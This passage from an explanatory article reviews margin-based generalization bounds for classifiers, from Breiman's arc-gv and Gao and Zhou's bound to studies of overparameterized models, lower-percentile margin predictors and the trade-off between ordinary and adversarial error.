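Breiman:                   error ≤ c·A(minimum training margin)
Gao and Zhou:              error ≤ K(θ) + c·[ A(θ) + √(K(θ)·A(θ)) ]
```

Each limit holds with high probability over the choice of training objects. Breiman's limit uses only the minimum margin. It is stronger than the first when every training object has a large margin, because A is then small and therefore less than its square root (0.01 against 0.1, for example). Breiman therefore designed arc-gv, an algorithm that makes the minimum training margin as large as possible. In his experiments, published in 1999, arc-gv achieved larger margins than AdaBoost but made more errors on test objects. Breiman took this as evidence against the whole explanation.

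Reyzin and Schapire replied in 2006 with *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*. They reproduced Breiman's result, but found that arc-gv had built deeper trees than AdaBoost, even with the same number of leaves. Deeper trees are more complex, and all three limits get worse as the voters get more complex. When they restricted both algorithms to trees with a single question, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had larger margins on most training objects and fewer test errors. Their reply defended the idea that margins matter, but weakened the case for using the minimum.

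Mason, Bartlett and Baxter had reached a similar view in 1998 with an algorithm called DOOM, short for direct optimisation of margins. DOOM takes the voters produced by AdaBoost and chooses new weights for them, using a cost that depends on the margins of all the training objects. It can reduce the margins of a few hard objects if this improves the margins of many others. On all but one of their data sets, DOOM had a lower test error than AdaBoost, in many cases despite making more training errors. They concluded from their plots that the minimum margin was not the critical factor.

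Gao and Zhou's 2013 bound helps explain why a few objects with small margins need not matter. Suppose there are 100,000 training objects and 1,000 possible voters, and every object has a margin of 0.2 except one, whose margin is 0.01. Leaving out the constants, Breiman's bound is about 8, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. Gao and Zhou's bound holds for every margin threshold θ at once, so we can choose θ = 0.2 and count the one object that falls below it, which gives about 0.02. If that object is mislabelled, a learner gains nothing by raising its margin.

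### What the limits can't tell us

These limits are now close to the best of their kind. Grønlund and colleagues proved that one can't improve Gao and Zhou's limit by much from the margins alone, because for some data the error is almost that high. Larsen and Schalburg settled the same question for linear classifiers, up to a constant factor. If every training object has a margin of at least γ and all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, the main term of their limit is ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) for n training objects. With n = 10,000, doubling γ from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts this term from 0.056 to 0.017, before multiplying by the constant.

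A smaller upper bound on a classifier's error rate does not imply that it makes fewer errors. If one classifier's error rate is at most 30% and another's is at most 10%, the first may still make fewer errors. The bounds are tight for the least favourable data, and the data at hand may be much more favourable to one classifier than to the other.

Training minimums are also comparable only between classifiers trained on the same set. An extra training object can lower the largest achievable minimum but never raise it, yet more data usually reduce the test error. In *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2020) calculated the largest achievable minimum and the test error exactly for very large random data sets. In their simplest case, with 800 equally variable measurements, the test error fell as they added training objects, until no linear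 classifier could separate the classes. The largest achievable minimum falls to zero at that point. They write that the classical margin bounds provide no insight into the test error in their models.

Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, kept the training set at 32 objects and raised the number of features. With enough features, every training object becomes a support vector, so all the training margins are equal. Their minimum, median and average are then the same number, and none can predict the test error better than the others. The paper tried two kinds of data. In the first, all features vary equally and a single feature determines the label. In the second, many features each carry weak evidence about the label. The minimum training margin rose with the number of features in both cases, but the test error rose in the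 first and fell in the second.

The first case also shows why input scaling matters. With n objects and d equally variable features, the minimum training margin is roughly √(d/n). It grows with d only because the inputs get longer. Their typical length is √d, so the margin relative to input length stays at about 1/√n, or 0.18 for 32 objects. Muthukumar and colleagues put these quantities into a standard upper bound on the error rate. Its main term is 4 × (1/margin) × √(nd)/n, which is about 4 for every d. The bound is therefore uninformative, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

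### Do lower percentiles predict better?

A low percentile of the margins might be a better predictor if the minimum is too fragile and the average too forgiving. Ryu, Hur and Park (2026) made this comparison in *Margin-Based Generalization for Quantum Machine Learning with Classical Data Encoding*. They simulated 19,440 training runs of small quantum neural networks, which compute with the states of quantum bits, on three tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. Their margins are differences between class probabilities on the training objects, so they are score margins, not distances. They tried to predict the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy.

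They scored each predictor in two ways. The information score measures how much a predictor reveals about which of two networks has the larger gap, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). It is the lowest value across choices of up to two training settings to hold fixed. The sign error is the weighted share of pairs that a predictor ranks in the wrong order, so guessing would score 0.5. They calculated it separately for many groups of similar networks and took the 90th percentile, to see how badly a predictor does in its poorer groups.

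| Predictor | Information score | Sign error, 90th percentile | Runs where the percentile is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median training margin | 0.0046 | 0.712 | 0% |
| Lower quartile | 0.0110 | 0.702 | 5.9% |
| 10th percentile | 0.0109 | 0.708 | 47.7% |
| Share of margins at or below 0.05 | 0.0156 | 0.706 | does not apply |
| Number of trainable parameters | 0.0002 | 0.772 | does not apply |

The lower quartile did better than the median on both scores, and counting the objects with small margins gave the highest information score. Objects near the boundary therefore carry more information about the gap than typical objects do. The 10th percentile did no better than the lower quartile. Ryu and colleagues record negative margins as zero, so the 10th percentile was zero in the nearly half of runs that misclassified more than 10% of the training objects. They did not test the minimum, which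 would be zero in every run with a training error and so could not rank those runs.

All of these predictors are weak. The mean sign error of the median margin was 0.480, barely better than guessing, and the predictor with the best information score removed under 2% of the uncertainty. Part of the reason is that on two of the three tasks the gaps were spread evenly around zero, and with 1,000 test objects chance alone can produce gaps of that size. A small gap also doesn't imply few errors, since a classifier that gets 40% of both sets wrong has no gap.

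### Fewer errors or fewer vulnerable objects

A larger distance from the boundary might at least go with fewer errors under attack. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, November 2026) relates a classifier's error under attack to its ordinary error, measuring both as the excess over the lowest ordinary error rate that any classifier could achieve. The excess error under attacks of size ε is at most the sum of two quantities and at least half that sum. The two quantities are the excess ordinary error and the share of all inputs whose predictions a change of size up to ε can alter, and neither is a minimum over inputs.

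A classifier can have a larger minimum margin than another and still make more errors. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that 60% of objects at each point belong to class 1, except in a stretch of length 0.05 in the middle, where 60% belong to class 2. One classifier predicts class 2 in that stretch and class 1 elsewhere. The other always predicts class 1.

| | Ordinary error | Error under attacks of size 0.01 |
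|---|---|---|
| Follows the stretch | 40% | 42.4% |
| Ignores the stretch | 41% | 41% |

The first classifier has two boundary points, and an attacker can change the prediction for any object within 0.01 of either. These objects are 4% of all objects, and the attack raises their error from 40% to 100%, which adds 2.4 percentage points to the classifier's overall error. The second classifier has no boundary to attack. On a large test set, the minimum signed margin would be close to −0.475 for the first classifier and minus infinity for the second. The minimum therefore ranks the two classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error, but in the opposite order from their error under attack.

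Zhang and colleagues prove that such conflicts can persist however much training data there is. They limit the extra ordinary error and ask how low the extra error under attack can go. If the limit is tight, a learning method has to follow every small stretch of the boundary and can do little about attacks. Loosening the limit lets the method smooth the boundary, which lowers the error under attack up to a point. In one of their examples, the size of the attack shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training objects. The best possible extra error under attack then shrinks like n^(−3/8), but only like n^(−1/3) for methods that also reach the best rate for ordinary error. Ignoring constants, the second error is about 1.5 times the first at 10,000 training objects and 1.8 times at a million.

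This result concerns the least favourable data in a broad family, so it does not imply that every data set has the conflict. In Olfat and Aswani's example, the classifier with the larger average margin makes fewer errors than the maximum-margin classifier, both without attacks and under small ones. At ε = 1.4, however, its robust accuracy is 50%, compared with the maximum-margin classifier's 75%.

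In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of a classifier on 400 objects, varying the amount of smoothing, and used held-out objects to select one. Selecting by ordinary error left many more inputs close to a boundary than selecting by error under attack did, and the difference grew with the size of the attack. Selecting by error under attack raised the ordinary error only modestly. They also applied their method, with selection by error under attack, to 569 breast tumours described by three measurements. Over 17 attack sizes from 0 to 0.08, the method's test error averaged 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for a neural network with adversarial training and 9.6% for a modified nearest-neighbour rule.
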